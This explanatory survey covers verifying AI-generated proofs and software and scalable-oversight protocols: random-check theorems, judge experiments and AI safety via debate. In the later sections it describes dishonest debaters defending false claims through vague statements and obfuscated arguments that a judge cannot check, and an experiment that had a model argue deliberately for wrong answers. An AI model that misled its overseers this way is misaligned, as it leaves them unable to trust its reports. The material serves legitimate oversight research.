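The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short because Mathlib already contained the zeta function. Buzzard contrasts this with the Hodge conjecture, which is about spaces defined by polynomial equations. The conjecture is that certain features of such a space's overall shape come from smaller pieces that are also defined by polynomial equations. Stating this in Lean requires the cycle class map, which takes each piece to the feature it represents, and Mathlib doesn't have it yet. That gap and others like it account for the more than 10,000 lines of new code. An error in any definition the formal statement relies on could turn it into a different conjecture, even if its last line looked correct.

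The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists them as a few infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's formal statement of the theorem is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code, and its file depends on over 250,000 lines there. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

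He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This argument is reasonable, but it works better for some mistakes than others. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition were loose enough to include groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. A person would have to find it by reading the definitions or by testing them on groups whose place is already known.

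### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution that blows up, meaning the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. The result settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Quanta Magazine reported that its Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence in it. Avigad and colleagues write that the result now seems to be in little doubt, although the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible".

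The exact statement matters here too. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth external force drives the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem permits this, as noted on thedreamers.us. Someone who heard only that fluids can blow up might assume that no external force acts on the fluid, which would be a different theorem.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked whether the Lean proof follows the written one. They found at least two places where it doesn't. They took no position on whether the written proof is correct.

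Such differences arise from how AI models translate proofs. The model starts with a correct formal statement of the theorem and drafts a Lean proof, using the written argument as a guide. It revises the draft until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, whether or not it still resembles the written one. If the written argument contains an error, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

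The researchers show this with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this fact, in which they factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stated that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial equals 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who assumed that the written proof was correct because the Lean code compiled would have accepted a bad argument.

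In the Navier–Stokes paper, the first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control the solution's derivatives up to order m, the written lemma uses derivatives of the input up to order m + 4:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (order m) ≤ C · ‖F‖ (order m + 4)

Here F is the input, N⁻¹F is the solution and C is a constant. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The two proofs sum different infinite series, and the one in the Lean proof requires an extra derivative.

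The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same, which bounds the effect of pressure at the edge of a large region. The written bound depends only on a measure of the size of the velocity difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper has an inequality linking the two measures, but it is in the wrong direction to recover the written bound from the Lean one. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses only a simpler case of that theorem and adds a different inequality.

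Comparing the texts by hand was slow and delicate, but GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in about three minutes when the researchers asked about the relevant passage. This is encouraging for a weaker judge, because a person can confirm a reported mismatch by looking at two formulas. A report of no mismatch is harder to check, because the judge has to trust that the model looked properly.

The theorem is proved, because Lean accepts a proof of a statement that people have read. The written argument is not verified, because the Lean proof takes a different route. The mismatches cast no doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof doesn't use the stronger bounds. Someone who wants to know whether a blow-up is possible needs only the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper may need its stronger bound, which only the written proof supports.

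### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They call the task "harder than any computational problem". They first compare it to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs.

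The argument starts with a passage in an imaginary textbook. The author chooses a polynomial p from an infinite list and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and writes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is correct for any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist, so r does not exist either.

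In their view, a faithful translator should translate the passage if N exists and refuse if it doesn't. The translator must therefore be able to decide whether N exists for every polynomial on the list. Polynomial equations with nine unknowns can describe computer programs. For each program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists if and only if the program runs forever on at least one input.

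This is harder than the halting problem. If we had a device that could tell us whether any program halts on any given input, we could ask about input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. But if the program halted on all of them, we would keep asking forever and never find out that N does not exist. The researchers prove that no cleverer use of the device would help. They also produce questions at every higher level of a standard scale of difficulty by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N.

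Lean's checks don't prevent the bad translation either. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the values x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 give a solution for every n, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1 and turns the remark into 4 = 4, so Lean accepts the passage even though N doesn't exist.

The mathematical result is correct, but it has little bearing on a reader who is checking one statement. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every passage in an infinite family. The reader has one passage, and may be able to settle it at a glance, as with x₁ + x₂ − n. The result also doesn't establish how often a translator will go wrong, since it is consistent with a translator that fails only on passages designed to defeat it. Similarly, people can check proofs even though there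 is no general method for deciding which formulas are provable.

The researchers also ask more of the translator than a journal would ask of a referee. A referee reading this passage would tell the author to prove that N exists. A translator could do something similar by making the existence of N a condition of the Lean theorem. That theorem is not quite what the author wrote, but it is true, and readers can see the missing step.

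Another of their examples is closer to an ordinary mistake. Suppose a translator formalising "there are infinitely many odd numbers" writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean will still accept a correct proof, because there are also infinitely many primes. More computing power would not help the kernel catch the mistake, because the intended statement exists only in English and the kernel has nothing to compare the Lean version with. A formal proof certifies that the Lean statement follows from the axioms, but nothing similar certifies that the translation is correct.

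It therefore matters in practice how often translations fail, and an attempt from the spring of 2026 went badly. Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. It had tested whether the translations were faithful mostly by asking other AI models. Members of the Lean community then read some of them. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been successfully formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry text and found that the system had proved exactly the parts already in Mathlib. If McCarthy is right, the AI reviewers passed a whole book of bad translations that a human expert could recognise quickly. Newer models may do better, but a judge who uses one to check a translation needs to know how often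 it passes bad translations of that kind.

### What the proofs for 123 software libraries cover

Most software has no equivalent of Fermat's one-line statement. Its developers have a general idea of what it should do, spread over documentation, tests and habits. To prove a program correct, someone must first write a specification, a precise description of correct behaviour.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem largely avoided this work by reusing existing tests. They chose 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. It can try millions of inputs and still miss one that triggers a bug. Claude's task was to prove that the test would succeed on every possible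 input.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer has told the program to check as it runs.) Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than a hundred million digits. The proofs take up about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, according to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

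The proofs are about the compiled instructions, which removes one common source of doubt. In other projects, an AI model writes a simplified version of a program in Lean and proves things about that version. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which this found real bugs in an Anthropic product, but warns that such a proof applies only to the simplified version and its specification. The warning is correct, though Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in it because they work for a firm that sells software verification. Anthropic's proofs still depend on a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If part of that model were wrong, a program could crash on a real machine in a way the proof had ruled out.

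The larger limitation is what the tests check. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would never crash, so it could satisfy the no-crash property unless the test also checked the output. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that its test never reaches. For zlib, a widely used compression format, Claude went further and proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. That result is much stronger, but it requires a formal version of an English document, and somebody has to judge whether the two match.

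An earlier zlib program, lean-zip, shows what a proof can miss. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, according to the blog kirancodes.me. A later test ran it 105 million times with Claude's help and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The test also found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime that Lean programs depend on.

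Some of the most serious software faults break rules that nobody wrote down. For example, a website may show one customer another customer's invoice without producing an error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these faults logic bugs and explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. A model's report of such a bug is a claim about how the software was supposed to behave, and the developers have to accept or reject it without a formal statement to check it against.

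## A person questions one model: small checks with known error rates

If a model reports a logic bug that shows an invoice to the wrong customer, the developer can ask which line of code does this and look at that line. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks like this justifies accepting a claim that the person could not have established alone.

Their work builds on the theory of interactive proofs, which *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined for computer programs. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a judge that has limited time, and both can make random choices. The exchange must be complete, so that true claims pass, and sound, so that false ones almost never do. The judge doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the judge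 need only trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

One of their examples is about squares in arithmetic with remainders. If we divide by 7 and keep only the remainder, the squares are 1, 2 and 4 (3² is 9, which leaves 2). Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square. The judge picks a random number from 1 to 6, squares it and secretly flips a coin. On heads the judge sends the square, and on tails the square multiplied by 3. The prover has to say which one the judge sent. This is easy if the claim is true, because three times a square always leaves 3, 5 or 6. If the prover had falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, the judge would send 1, 2 or 4 equally often either way, and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. With 7 the judge could just list the squares, but for very large numbers with unknown factors,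 nobody knows a fast way to identify squares that always works.

### Adding up the evidence

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the judge is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. In their main example, an organiser asks a language model for a conference schedule, and the model produces one along with the claim that it has no conflicts. Before asking any questions, the organiser lists every requirement that must hold for the claim to be true, for instance that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The schedule and the list stay fixed throughout, and a revised schedule needs a new review.

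Two numbers describe how good a check is. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong is a pass. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They reject if any check fails or the rounds run out, and accept when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-pass rate they will tolerate. For a δ of 5%, the score must reach 20. If q̄ is ½, each pass doubles the score, so five passes bring it to 32.

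Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim is then accepted with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so on average the score doesn't grow. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. This limit holds whenever the gambler stops, so the organiser can accept as soon as the score is high enough. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with, so the score alone doesn't give that probability.

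This theorem assumes that q and c are valid in every round, after any conversation the model might bring about, but it doesn't assume that the model is honest or that the rounds are independent. For the schedule, q follows from the random draw. A value for c is much harder to justify because it has to cover a model that gives accurate entries in a form that is easy to misread. A success rate averaged over many reviewers doesn't establish such a value.

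Their other theorem is about true claims. Suppose that in round m an honest model answers adequately with probability at least aₘ, and that the person then checks the answer correctly with probability at least cₘ. If the score needs K rounds to reach the threshold, the review accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

Here the model does have to be honest and competent. The theorem also assumes that a true claim always passes a round when the model answers well and the person checks the answer correctly, and that the person has time for K rounds. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail because of a mistake.

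Under the protocol, an organiser can follow up on suspicious answers if each question still has a fixed chance of being a random draw and the model can't tell which questions are random. The follow-ups may well find a conflict, but they add nothing to the guarantee. If only a fifth of the questions are random draws, each pass provides about a fifth as much evidence.

### When a few random checks are enough

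Rusins Freivalds published a check in 1977 that suits this method well. It tests whether a claimed product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, is correct. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a model returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50.

The judge picks a random column t of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by t, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times t. If t is (1, 1), B times t is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times t is (41, 94), so the judge rejects C. The choice (0, 1) also exposes the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it because they leave out C's second column. The wrong product therefore passes with probability ½.

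A wrong product passes one round with probability at most ½, even if the matrices are enormous and only one entry is wrong. If every number in t is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry of C, switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, in that entry's row, by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both before and after, so at most one of the two equally likely choices lets C pass. With a new random t each round, a wrong product passes ten rounds with probability at most 1/1,024. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, and ten rounds of the check take about 30 million.

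The conference schedule is much less suitable for random checks. Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A random check misses the violation with probability 19/20, and since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01, the organiser needs about 90 checks to bring the false-pass rate down to 1%. Checking all 20 requirements once takes less work. Avoiding repeats doesn't make sampling worthwhile either, because after 19 different checks there is still a 5% chance that the violated requirement is the one left unchecked.

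If a false schedule had to violate half of its requirements, seven random checks would be enough, since the chance of finding no violation would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. That chance would be the same for a list of a million requirements.

Human error makes the difference larger. Suppose the organiser does each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately. A schedule with no conflicts is then guaranteed only about a 16% chance of passing 90 rounds (0.98⁹⁰), compared with 87% for seven rounds. If the organiser instead checked all 20 requirements once, they would accept a conflict-free schedule at least 67% of the time and miss a single violation in a flawed one at most 2% of the time. The organiser could improve all these figures by looking twice before recording each result.

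Sampling is therefore useful only when a false claim has to fail a large share of the possible checks. Freivalds' method meets this condition because one wrong entry in C changes the result for half of the columns the judge might pick. Most arguments lack this property, and a single bad step among hundreds can make the conclusion false. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a schedule with 100 requirements, checked by a person who is right 90% of the time. Accepting the schedule with a tolerated false-pass rate of 5% would take 332 passed checks, but they assume the person has time for 20.

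They also ask when splitting up a review helps a person who has a fixed amount of effort. One reviewer recomputes the whole product of two 20 × 20 matrices, and another does five rounds of Freivalds' check, both with the same arithmetic tool. The aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Recomputing misses the first target because the assumed chance of a slip is 6.2%. Five rounds meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and 91% of true ones. Four rounds would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. But the reliability figures come from a formula the researchers chose for illustration. If they halve the mental load they assumed for recomputing, recomputing also meets both targets.

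### Models in place of the person

In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a second language model played the judge in most runs, and no people took part in the experiments. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five short claims. On each of up to twelve turns, the judge could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that looked weakest. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the prover had never changed it.

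They used two sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Humanity's Last Exam is harder and covers many more subjects, and they used 513 of its multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Prover and judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
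| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

The first two judges' verdicts on GPQA Diamond were quite informative. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes to show much about its judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance, so its verdicts were useless at best. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. The only pair known to have done well on the harder questions had one of the strongest available models as its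 judge, and even that judge accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

Some mistakes are easier for a weak judge to catch than others. On GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions, every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right, although it accepted only about 15 of 93. Sedoc and colleagues point out that a judge can ask how one step of a calculation follows from another without knowing the answer. But the judge has to know something about the subject to catch a factual error.

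Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to GPQA Diamond and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when the researchers told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes are concentrated in the hardest questions, where Haiku is also weak, while the deliberate ones covered all 198 questions. A judge's record against planted errors may therefore overstate how well it catches real ones.

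These experiments don't test the theorems, because the judges chose their own questions instead of drawing them at random, and decided for themselves when to accept, without keeping a score. We also can't learn from the experiments how reliably a person would carry out the checks, and we need to know that to apply either theorem.

### One step per judge

An older experiment did use people, and it divided the work even further. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research group Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each rated how likely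 one step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The judges gave 1,552 ratings to the 207 steps of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Without seeing an argument, they did no better than guessing. With the best settings for combining their ratings, the method accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers picked those settings after seeing the data. A more ordinary rule, which passed a step if roughly three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes to the rule changed the results a lot.

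In eight of the nine false passes, judges did not notice that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The whole review makes this clear, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a quotation of 200 characters. More judges per step would not have solved this, because they would have lacked the same information.

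The schedule has a complete list of requirements, so a false claim about it always fails at least one check. An argument about a film review has no such list, and the claim can be false even though each step looks fine to someone who sees only that step.

### When people's answers define what is correct

Zhang and colleagues admit only statements with a decidable truth value, such as "This schedule has no conflicts." "This is the best programme for the people attending" doesn't qualify if informed organisers disagree about what makes a programme good. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for it, so q can't be calculated.

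Another approach treats people's judgements as correct by definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a task as a computation in which a person sometimes answers a question. For example, a model might draft a long contract, and a lawyer could judge whether each passage is acceptable. The model outputs a claim about what the computation would produce if people answered every question. Here the judge is a program, which has to test this claim while using people's answers to only a few of the questions.

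In one protocol, the model first writes down all the answers it says people would give to a set of questions. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change any answers later. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks some of the questions at random, asks people, and compares their answers with the model's list.

This works only for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. If that fraction is 1%, a model that claims a false result must have got more than 1% of the answers wrong. A sample of 200 questions would miss every wrong answer with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and a larger sample would reduce this. Robustness guarantees that a false claim fails many checks, which was not true of the conference schedule.

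Guan and colleagues made the method faster by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on the other questions. This needs no cryptography, but the model must be unable to store notes outside the saved state. In their test, where an image classifier stood in for the person, the judge needed about 76 answers for a computation that used up to 67 million. The false-pass rate was below one in a trillion, which 76 random checks can achieve only if a false result would need around 30% of the answers to be wrong.

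Many important questions aren't nearly that robust. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is, one bad passage changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a single careless reader, but it doesn't help much with sampling. With 500 passages and three readers each, a model could hide one bad passage by misreporting two of the 1,500 answers. No protocol can avoid this problem for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

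This approach can handle questions with no agreed standard of truth, such as whether a clause is fair, but the result is then a claim about what people would say. It also assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question. When informed people disagree, someone has to choose whom to ask and how to combine their answers, and a different panel could change which result counts as correct.

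## Two models argue before a judge: what the theory of debate guarantees

A judge who checks a few random steps of a model's long argument will probably miss a single bad one. A second, equally capable model might know where the bad step is, and if it points there, the judge can check only that step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle.

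In the debate game, two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one who gave more true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, but neither has to defend a lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Only experiments can show whether that holds for real models and people. The theory determines when it holds for ideal debaters and how much computing power they would need.

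Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of answering Bob, he would have won, because Bali was a good enough counterargument to Alaska. The debate stays short because it follows only one line through all the possible arguments, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or prices.

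Bob also has to refute only one of Alice's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. Letting one refutation decide the debate would be unfair to a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a weak one counts against Alice only if she overstated her confidence in it.

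### Finding the error in a long count

A small version of one of their examples, counting primes, shows how the challenges work. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must split the range in two and give a count for each part, and the two counts must add up to 26. Bob picks a part with a false count, and Alice splits that part in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for its parts | Part Bob picks |
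|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 0–49: 15; 50–99: 11 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 50–74: 6; 75–99: 5 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 75–87: 2; 88–99: 3 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 88–93: 2; 94–99: 1 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 88–90: 1; 91–93: 1 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 91: 1; 92–93: 0 | 91 |

Alice now has to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 13. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but whenever a total is false, at least one of its two parts is false. If Alice had said 25, she could have given correct counts to the end, whichever ranges Bob disputed.

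For numbers up to a billion, the debate takes 30 rounds instead of six. The same method works on a simulation of a million steps. Alice states the final result and the state halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob chose, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step.

To describe how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle questions that have certificates, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range. If Bob may reply once, the judge can settle questions of this form:

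There is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with Alice.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, however long it takes. This follows from a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. Alice then has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given Go position under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves. Two players can debate this by playing the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

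The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads only that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The researchers prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

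Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count for every range that comes up. If Bob knows only that the total is wrong, he has to guess which half contains the error.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues recount in *Writeup*. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew too little physics to solve them. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning was most convenient. The team responded with cross-examination. For AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement and questioning the copy later, without telling it how the debate has gone since. Human debaters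 can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

The team found no fix for what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find one of the few flawed ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that RSA-2048 is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false. If Bob could always tell which one, Bob could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would break a widely used kind of encryption. If Bob guesses, the debate will almost certainly end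 on a range that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because Bob could explain that Alice's claims are much harder to check than the proof behind the quick test. They also give a more general recipe. Let F be the false claim that Alice wants to defend. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

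1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because in logic "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. If A is true, claim 2 is the false one, because F is false. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob knows this but can't tell which. Alice then defends each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so Bob's chance of picking it is 1 in 1,024.

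Bob can truthfully object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. A claim that the judge picks at random will always be right in the correct argument, and will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the false one. If the judge sides with Alice in such cases, false arguments will win, but if the judge sides with Bob, honest arguments will lose as well.

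Barnes and Christiano could build false arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied. The honest arguments looked similar. In two that they mapped, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim for the honest side to win. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws.

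They also noticed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn and trust them because they have worked well in the past. A model could have similar knowledge, and debate might not give the judge access to it.

### Making the honest strategy affordable

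In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set two efficiency goals for debate. The honest debater should win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements should stay fixed, however long the task is. They achieved both goals with cross-examination, and the honest debater needs about T log T steps for a task that takes T steps.

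In this method, Alice writes out the whole computation, including every point where it needs a human judgement. Bob names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob can check each step separately. But she has to write everything down in steps that a person could judge, so the method doesn't work for the enormous arguments that made the PSPACE result attractive.

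The theory models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step without revealing how. The debaters can consult it without limit, which amounts to assuming that the models can predict very accurately what people would say. When the judge consults it, developers have to ask real people, so the theory counts only the judge's questions towards the human effort a debate requires. The judge is a program, whereas in the work of Zhang and colleagues it is a fallible person.

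The black box is also the reason for having a second debater. Without an oracle, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. That theorem fails for some computations that consult an oracle, but two competing provers avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues need only one prover if the computation is robust or the oracle's answers follow a certain kind of algebraic pattern.

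People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer yes with some probability. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out those with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgement. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would see a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

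This version requires a limit, K, on how strongly the result depends on the raters. If every probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a yes at the end may shift by at most K points. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it grows with K² and can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol tests whether Alice's prediction is within 1/600 of the true share, which takes about 20 million ratings of one question with the protocol's constants. The researchers proved a version of the theorem in Lean with different constants.

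### Prover and estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, the debate reaches a claim that people can judge directly.

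Before the first round, Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the original question is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and Alice gets a small payment if it matches Alice's own answer. After that, the payoff to Alice in each round is

w × s × (outcome − p)

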